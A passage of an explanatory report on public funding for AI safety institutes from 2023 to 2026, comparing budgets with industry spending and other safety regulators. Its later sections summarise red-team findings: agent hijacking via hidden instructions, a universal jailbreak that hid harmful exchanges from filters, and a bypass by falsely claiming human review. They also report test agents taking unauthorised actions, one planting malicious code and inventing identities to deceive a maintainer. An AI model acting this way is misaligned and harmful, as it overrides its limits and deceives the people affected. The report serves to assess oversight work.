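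Agents cost even more to test, because a single task can take hundreds of steps. Later in 2025, Princeton researchers and their collaborators spent about $40,000 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran agents built on nine models through nine tests. The agents made 21,730 attempts, at an average of $1.84 each.

A test for dangerous capabilities adds costs that a public benchmark doesn't have. Suppose an institute writes 50 hacking tasks and gives an agent ten attempts at each task with each of five sets of tools and instructions, because a poor set-up can make a capable model look weak. At $1.84 each, the 2,500 attempts cost $4,600. If each task would take a skilled person two days and each attempt costs $100, they cost $250,000. The institute also has to pay people to try the tasks to find out how hard they are. Three experts per task, each working 16 hours at $100 an hour, would cost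 another $240,000. The $100 figures are assumptions, but they show how longer tasks raise both bills, and free access from the developer removes only the bill for the agent's attempts.

The US center's 2026 figures include staff and all other costs. Its average of at most $650,000 per evaluation, calculated earlier, covers both quick checks and long studies, so it can't be compared directly with the Princeton figure. NIST's budget request does allow a comparison over time. With $11m, the center would publish four evaluation reports in fiscal 2027, or one for every $2.75m. With the $27m or $28m that NIST's documents request, it would publish eight, or one for every $3.4m to $3.5m, about a quarter more per report. This is modest evidence of rising costs, because the center also does other work and NIST may have set cautious targets.

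A full programme of testing would still cost far less than infrastructure. The EU's AI Office must cover ten major providers and four serious threats. If each provider released three important models a year, testing every model for every threat would take 120 evaluations. At $650,000 each, they would cost $78m, or about 40% of the low total. That seems affordable, though the cost could be higher because several institutes test the same models and each evaluation covers only one moment in a model's development. If the cost per evaluation doubled every year, the same programme would cost $312m in 2028, more than all the governments in the low total now spend combined.

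It is unclear whether costs will double. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly, which makes old tests cheaper to repeat, but institutes need new and longer tests as models improve. Testers can also use AI to write tasks and read transcripts. Expert time is harder to save, especially in biological and nuclear work, where few people can judge whether an answer is right.

### Nuclear power, aviation and medicines

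A second comparison is with other industries whose products can kill people, where governments have decided over decades how much to spend on checking those products. The table gives rounded American figures for about 2024. The agencies' budgets come from their own documents, and the industry figures come from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics and the health data company IQVIA.

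| Safety body | Yearly budget | Size of the industry | Budget as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $0.94bn | $25bn, cost of generating nuclear power | 3.8% |
| Federal Aviation Administration, safety staff and inspections | $1.7bn | $250bn, airlines' revenue | 0.7% |
| Food and Drug Administration, human medicines | $2.3bn | $450bn, net spending on medicines | 0.5% |
| US center, 2026 | $0.01bn | $86bn, OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating costs | 0.01% |
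| Public AI safety money worldwide, 2026 | $0.2bn | The same $86bn | 0.2% |

The US center would need about $430m a year to match the share for medicines, which is 43 times its present budget and more than four times the $100m that Representative Obernolte has suggested. It would need over $3 billion to match nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends about $10m for each of the country's 94 or so operating reactors, the same as the US center's budget for the whole AI industry.

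The comparison is imperfect because these agencies license products, inspect sites and enforce the law, while the US center runs voluntary tests. A fairer comparison would use only the part of each agency that does testing and technical research, which is much smaller. Nuclear and aviation regulators also have thousands of reactors, aircraft, factories and crews to check, so their work grows with the industry. The center has a few dozen models a year to check, however many people use them.

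The regulators' budgets also leave out most of the cost of safety. Drug companies pay for clinical trials, which cost far more than the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and airlines pay for their own maintenance. A regulator with legal powers can make companies produce evidence at their own expense, while a voluntary testing body has to produce more of it itself, which is an argument for giving that body a larger budget relative to its duties.

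Company fees also cover nearly all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget and most of the cost of reviewing medicines. A fee of 0.1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating costs would raise $86m a year, more than the UK institute's current budget. It would also create a new kind of dependence on the industry, although drug regulators have had that problem for more than 30 years.

Car safety is closer to the center's work, and CSIS proposes it as a model. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars, and most manufacturers use the ratings in their advertising. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press story, makes the same comparison but adds that the car regulator publishes its data and sets national standards. The US center has stopped publishing its results, so buyers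 can't use them to compare AI models. More money alone wouldn't let the center create the commercial pressure that makes car companies want good ratings.

Nuclear, aviation and drug regulators grew after accidents and scandals had shown legislators what could go wrong, and they know from experience which checks prevent deaths. AI testers are still working out which measurements predict harm, so a budget set at 0.5% of the industry's size could pay for a lot of testing of the wrong things. But aviation is now very safe, and a young technology with poorly understood failures could reasonably need governments to spend a larger share of the industry's size on safety than they do for aviation.

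### How the ratios moved from 2023 to 2026

Public money for AI safety has grown since 2023, but every private sum that can be tracked over time has grown faster. The table's figures for earlier years are calculated the same way as the low total, at 2026 exchange rates so that currency movements don't affect the trend.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety money, low total | $68m | $105m | $143m | $199m |
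| Four companies' capital expenditure | $150bn | $250bn | $410bn | $730bn |
| Capital expenditure per public dollar | 2,200 | 2,400 | 2,900 | 3,700 |
| Developers' operating costs per public dollar | – | – | 320 | At least 430 |
| Philanthropic commitments per public dollar | – | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6 to 9 |

The public total includes £50m for the UK institute in each of the first two years (half of its initial £100m), £66m for 2025 and £60m for 2026. It includes ARIA's programme from 2024 and the other institutes from when they open. Public money almost tripled over the three years, while capital expenditure grew almost fivefold.

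The figure for 2023 is the least reliable. The British taskforce was still hiring, and if it spent £25m that year instead of £50m, the public total would be about $35m and the ratio about 4,300. The ratio would then have fallen sharply in 2024 before rising again. The increase from 2024 to 2026 doesn't depend on how much the taskforce spent in 2023.

Japan's large supplementary budget accounts for all of the growth in public money in 2026. Outside Japan, the total was about $140m in both 2025 and 2026. A new Australian institute and European testing contracts roughly offset the £6m cut that DSIT had planned for the UK institute. Without Japan's money, capital expenditure per public dollar would have reached about $5,200 in 2026.

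Earlier comparisons between countries had the same problem with one-off and multi-year sums. Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI* (2024) ranked the US below Britain, the EU, Canada and Singapore by money announced so far. But the American $10m was for one year, while the Canadian sum covered five. The group also assumed five years for the EU's €46.5m, or €9.3m a year, about the same as the American budget at the time. It acknowledged that the US ranked in the middle on an annual basis, so its headline reflected the length of the pledges as much as their size. The US trailed Britain under either method.

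The ratio will probably stay about the same or rise in 2027. Spread over three years, the extra £120m would add about $54m a year to the UK institute's budget. If Congress also approved the increase to $28m shown in the slides from NIST (2026), the US center would have about $17m more. The low total would then be about $270m if Japan provided another ¥8.8bn, and about $210m if it didn't.

Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion for the largest data centre companies, a group that may include more than these four. Dividing these forecasts by the two public totals gives $3,700 to $5,500 of capital expenditure per public dollar. Only the lowest of these ratios would match the 2026 level.

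A slowdown in construction would lower the ratio even if no government spent more. LaC News24 reports that Bank of America expects the companies' investment to exceed the cash they generate by about $163 billion in 2027. If lenders became reluctant to lend and capital expenditure fell back to its 2025 level, the ratio would drop to between 1,500 and 2,000. The institutes would be no better equipped, and they would still have to test every model the companies had already built.

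## Whether the money changed how resources are used

Public money for AI safety almost tripled between 2023 and 2026, but spending can rise without changing how resources are used. For example, a ministry can rename an old programme or pay for tests whose results nobody uses. The table lists six criteria for telling a real shift in resources from a symbolic one.

| Test | Signs of a real shift | Signs of a symbolic one |
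|---|---|---|
| Growth | Spending is several times its level before 2023 | Spending is close to the old level |
| Additionality | The money pays for work nobody else would have done | Old work continues under a new heading |
| Survival | Budget and testing outlast a change of government or name | The institute stays open but loses money or duties |
| Share | Safety gets at least 6% of public spending on AI | Spending to promote AI grows much faster |
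| Staff | Skilled people join from companies and universities | Existing officials fill the posts |
| Output | Developers or regulators act on the results | Nobody acts on them |

The 6% comes from a study of American research grants before 2023. It is a rough yardstick, and no government has adopted it as a target.

These tests measure change, but *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades each country's present capacity for safety research. The top grade requires institutions, funding, methods and published results, but a national research body alone is enough for a B. A country that had such a body before 2023 could therefore earn a B without spending anything extra.

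### What governments spent before 2023

Governments had no separate budgets for AI safety before 2023, but some of their general research grants paid for it. The most detailed estimate is for the US. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* searched the grants that NSF's computing directorate made in fiscal 2018 to 2022 and classified a random sample of 100 from each year by title and abstract. It estimated that about 6% of the directorate's AI money went to robustness and safety, meaning work on keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and about 2% each to interpretability and fairness.

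The analysts found no trend in the safety share over the five years, but they could easily have missed one. At a 6% share, each year's sample would contain at most about six safety grants, and chance alone could double or halve that number.

NSF was spending nearly $800m a year on AI research. If safety's share of that spending was the same across the agency as in its computing directorate, about $48m a year went to safety. Much of that safety research presumably concerned image recognition, robots and other systems far from today's frontier models, so the baseline under the narrow definition is close to zero. NSF also had about $20m a year in programmes devoted to trustworthy AI, but this figure seems to include the $10m a year for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which opened only in 2023.

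The US center has also had slightly more money than its appropriations. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that the center received a $10m loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. The loan brought the center's 2026 funding to about $15m and would raise the low worldwide total from $199m to about $204m.

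How much American spending has grown depends on the definition. Under the narrow definition, spending rose from almost nothing to $15m a year. Under the broad one, the center and the remaining NSF safety grants add $14m to $19m to a base of $48m, a rise of 30% to 40%. The true rise may be smaller. In July 2026 lawmakers questioned the president's science adviser about nearly $1 billion of NSF grants that the administration had held up. If such cuts eliminated a third of the older safety research, the loss of $16m would cancel most or all of the gain. This is hard to check because agencies don't report AI research spending in a standard or timely way, as SCSP (2024), another Washington think tank, complained.

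Growth is clearer in Britain. UK Research and Innovation began a £33m programme on trustworthy autonomous systems in 2020, much of it about robots and vehicles. Over four years that is about £8m a year, and the UK institute's budget for 2025–26 was eight times that yearly figure. Singapore had worked on AI testing since 2019, so its institute was less of a change.

### New work or old work under a new heading

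Work that relies on state secrets, such as checking what a model tells people about nuclear weapons, is clearly the least likely to have happened without public money. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, helped Anthropic build a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations about them. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company already uses the classifier on conversations with its Claude models. No total for AI safety includes the agency's staff time, so this shift in resources is missing from the budgets.

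Public money less clearly added to the testing of unreleased models, because companies also pay other outsiders to do it. OpenAI put its safeguards against biological misuse through more than 5,000 hours of testing in addition to the governments' work. Those testers might have found some of the same flaws without the institutes. But government testers have security clearances and no commercial contract with the company, a combination few private testers could offer.

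The research grants probably paid for new work. The UK institute's Alignment Project turned away 93% of applicants, and some of the 60 winners would have struggled to find other funders. The European Commission's redeployed money also partly changed how resources are used, because it now serves a different purpose. France and Singapore mostly gave existing bodies a new title.

Moving existing money could also have helped the US center. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can move roughly 70% of the agency's research money between priorities. That is about $590m of the $844m appropriated for 2026, and less than 2% of that $590m would have doubled the center's budget. NIST moved $1m at most. Congress's instruction to give the center "up to" $10m may have discouraged NIST from moving more.

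### New governments and new names

The UK institute has kept its budget since the governing party changed in July 2024 and the institute was renamed in February 2025, but its mandate has narrowed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, counts two shifts in 15 months, from general safety towards national security, and argues that the new name removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority.

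The institute's list of publications partly supports this criticism. Judging by titles and summaries, none of its posts is about bias or discrimination, whether from before or after February 2025. The government dropped a promise to deal with bias, but the institute has continued to study society, publishing work since the renaming on chatbots and voters, persuasion, flattery by AI models, and AI's effect on office work.

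The US center kept its appropriation after President Trump took office in January 2025, but it later lost its freedom to publish. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) contains a letter in which the Republican senator asked the White House to let the center publish again. He said its findings on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. The letter also describes an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, which told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills. The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

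The center's second new name came after Trump told the government in October 2026 to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The same month, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to a report by The Information summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move could matter more than the new name because the center has 20 to 50 staff.

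The center's funding may also be shrinking. Unless some of the Technology Modernization Fund loan is left over, it fell by a third when the new fiscal year began in October, from about $15m a year to a rate of $10m. The cut required no decision by Congress.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* also describes the international network's coordinating role as increasingly nominal, because the US had withdrawn from joint testing. Later events weaken that claim. In July 2026 the British and American bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and the network met in Seoul. The assessment came after the order to stop publishing, so the order either had exceptions or did not cover Chinese models.

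### Safety's share of government spending on AI

The US government is spending far more on promoting AI than on testing it. Its largest programme is the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy leads work to apply AI to scientific research. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The center's $15m is 0.3% of the agencies' $5 billion, or 1.5% of one year's spending if the $5 billion is spread evenly over five years.

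Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies while total federal science funding falls, so not all of it is new. Both chambers of Congress also rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the energy department's AI and quantum office. The criticism that safety budgets are symbolic because governments redeployed existing money would also apply to much of the Genesis Mission.

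Safety's share is larger when the sums compared are at a similar stage. The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would allow up to $467.8m for Genesis work in three energy department offices. The $27m that the president requested for the center is 5.8% of that, just under the 6% threshold, and its current $10m is 2.1%. Both percentages would be lower if the comparison included other agencies' AI programmes. The whole federal request for AI research was already $1.8 billion in fiscal 2023, according to GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement*.

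Britain does much better. The UK institute's £240m is 12% of the £2 billion the government set aside for its AI action plan over the four years from 2026–27. According to Highways Magazine, the plan's other spending includes a 20-fold expansion of public computing for research, as well as university courses, fellowships and a fund to help public services adopt AI.

UK Research and Innovation has separately committed £1.6 billion to AI over the same four years, making AI its biggest single investment area, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. "Responsible and trustworthy AI" is one of six priorities, but the government doesn't give its share of the money. The research body spends some of the £1.6 billion on DSIT's behalf, so it may overlap with the £2 billion. If there is no overlap, the institute's share of the combined total falls to 6.7%.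 Adding up to £750m for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, which will serve many sciences, lowers it to 5.5%. The extra £120m from October 2026 raises it to about 7%, even with the rest of that month's package added to the total.

Some British safety spending is also counted within the money for promotion. For example, one of the first four contests in the scheme for buying research from British companies is for tools that test the security of AI agents, and is run with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

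IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850m a year on AI testing if it gave it the same share of its total budget as Britain does. This looks too high. Britain spends about £1.35 trillion a year in total and the US federal government about $7 trillion, so the American equivalent of the British institute's £66m would be about $340m. IFP may have used a measure of the British budget that excludes pensions, benefits and debt interest. Either figure is more than 20 times the American center's present funding.

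Japan's regular budget for fiscal 2025 gave AI innovation about 300 times as much as AI safety. Even with the one-off ¥8.8bn for safety in the supplementary budget, safety's share was at most 5%, and lower if that budget also paid for AI promotion.

### People moving into government and out again

Britain has the best evidence of skilled people moving into public testing. The UK institute (UK AISI) reported in February 2024 that it had hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and 23 researchers since October 2023. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and more than 100 by 2026.

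Hiring from industry adds more to a government's knowledge than to the number of people working on safety. Geoffrey Irving was already a safety researcher at DeepMind when he left to become the institute's chief scientist. His move probably added nothing to the field's total, but it gave British officials someone who could judge a developer's claims. IAPS describes this as one purpose of the first institutes, which could become centres of AI expertise inside government. Irving has since left, as have other senior people in London, Washington and Brussels, so governments will have to keep paying to replace the expertise they lose.

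American government pay makes the same movement difficult. IFP bases its estimates on a technical salary of $195,200, which is the top of the ordinary government scale in Washington and about $26,000 more than the highest salary in NIST's 2027 request. It says senior researchers would need more. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 including overheads, so the $16m increase in NIST's request would pay for at most 46 technical employees, even if NIST spent it on nothing else.

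The EU's AI Office has gained people from industry but also lost staff, while Japan's institute has mostly borrowed staff from other public bodies.

### Published evaluations and what developers changed

Judging by titles and summaries, the UK institute's publications from February 2024 to October 2026 include eight evaluations that name the models tested. Two appeared in 2024, one in 2025 and five in 2026. They cover closed models, including OpenAI's o1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and several versions of Anthropic's Claude, as well as Chinese open-weight models.

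UK AISI had evaluated more than 30 models by December 2025, but the three published evaluations that named the models covered only five. The institute had shared its results mainly within government and with companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The trends report combined two years of results without giving a separate evaluation for each model. The institute had perhaps £150m to spend over the period, or about £5m per model, though that sum also paid for research, software and grants.

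Published evaluations are a poor measure of influence because a developer can fix a flaw before anyone outside hears of it. The strongest evidence of influence comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US center attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers found two new security flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions make an AI agent obey an attacker. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

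The UK institute worked on safeguards against biological misuse in the same product and in GPT-5 from May to August 2025. OpenAI gave it unfinished safeguards, models without some of their restrictions, and the written reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. The institute would break a safeguard, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would try again. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed the product in response to some, and changed how it enforced its rules or retrained the classifiers in response to others.

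Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports a larger change. Government testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past safeguards for many kinds of request. It hid harmful exchanges in a form that Anthropic's filters missed. Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that method. It also fixed a simpler weakness that let users get past the filters by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the exchange.

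These descriptions come from the companies, which chose what to disclose and benefit from looking cooperative. OpenAI had also switched off its system for banning abusive accounts during the testing, so some of the flaws were harder for real attackers to exploit than they sound. Still, the descriptions are specific, and the British institute published its own. Every change they report is to a safeguard or a product. Neither company reports delaying or cancelling a model because of a government's test.

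Testing can also do harm. According to eWeek, agents in one of the UK institute's cyber tests in the summer of 2026 took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. The institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and turned off the developers' safeguards.

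In response, Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its monitoring, and OpenAI promised to review how it agrees to outside tests, including requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The institute's findings may have contributed to that improvement, but Anthropic also had its own incidents to learn from. The developers' new caution could also give testers less freedom.

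Regulators appear to have used the results less. The center's tests apparently had little influence when the US restricted exports of Anthropic's models, and no regulator is responsible for acting on the UK institute's findings.

### Symbolic spending or good value

Critics can point first to how small the budgets are. IFP estimates that the US center would need $84m a year to do everything the president's AI plan asks of it, and $26m for a minimal version. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes $67m to $155m a year for an enlarged center, plus set-up costs of $155m to $275m. Representative Obernolte's figure of about $100m is within that annual range. By these estimates, the center had 10% to 22% of what it needed in 2026.

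The lack of money showed when Anthropic released Mythos Preview. IFP recounts that the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in bank executives. It adds that CISA, which helps protect American infrastructure, still couldn't use the model weeks later. The government would have been better prepared if it had moved resources into testing.

Budgets also seem to follow the news, as when Britain added its £120m after months of incidents involving AI agents. Such funding may be cut when attention fades. Even a well-funded institute depends on voluntary access to models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that by early 2026 Parliament had not passed the proposed Frontier AI Bill, which would make evaluations compulsory. The paper adds that tests can show a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one, which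 limits what more funding for testing can achieve.

The timing argument is weaker outside Britain. The US administration prepared its $27m request before Mythos Preview came out, and Japan approved its ¥8.8bn before the incidents of 2026. Public alarm also isn't a bad reason to spend if the funding continues.

Supporters argue that small sums can buy a lot in a young field. In the *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists in AI reliability and security judged which research areas would improve substantially with $10m over two years. That is about £3.7m a year, or 6% of the UK institute's budget. IFP similarly compares the center's $84m with the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The flaws found in 2025 affected products with very many users. The UK institute also gives away Inspect, its testing software, so other governments don't have to build their own.

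High value per pound is plausible, but the evidence is not enough to establish an average. Developers publish successes, while tests that find nothing or repeat a company's own work leave little public record. Extra money may also achieve less as testers find the easy flaws. The *Expert Survey* identifies important areas, such as protecting the supply chain, where $10m would not be enough and governments would need to make large, long-term investments.

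The critics have the stronger case on the size of the shift, and the supporters on what the money bought. Britain has built a team that can find serious flaws in frontier systems, which no government had in 2022, so its use of resources has changed even if the sums are small. The US showed in 2025 that a tiny team could do the same work, then limited what the team could publish. The US record is a stronger argument against how the administration has run its center than against funding one.

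### Results by country

A dash means that the evidence is missing or that it is too early to judge.

| | Growth | Additionality | Survival | Share | Staff | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Pass | Partly | Pass | Pass, narrowly | Pass | Pass |
| US | Partly | Partly | Partly | Fail | Partly | Pass |
| EU | Pass | Partly | – | – | Partly | – |
| Japan | Pass | Partly | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
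| Canada | Pass | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| Australia | Pass | Pass | – | – | – | – |
| Singapore | – | Fail | – | – | – | – |

France, South Korea, India and China have no marks, because they lack separate figures or a record of results that developers acted on.

Japan passes the growth and survival tests because its institute's funding rose sharply under a new prime minister, though one from the same party. It fails the output test because the institute had mainly produced guides for companies, but a few successful evaluations of frontier models would change that result. Australia's institute passes the additionality test because the government created a new budget line and new jobs, but it is too new for most of the other tests.

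The marks for the US are the most likely to be wrong. The NSA doesn't publish its budget, so the classified testing that Trump ordered in June 2026 could involve more people and money than the center has ever had. In that case the US might already pass the tests for growth and staff without outsiders being able to tell.
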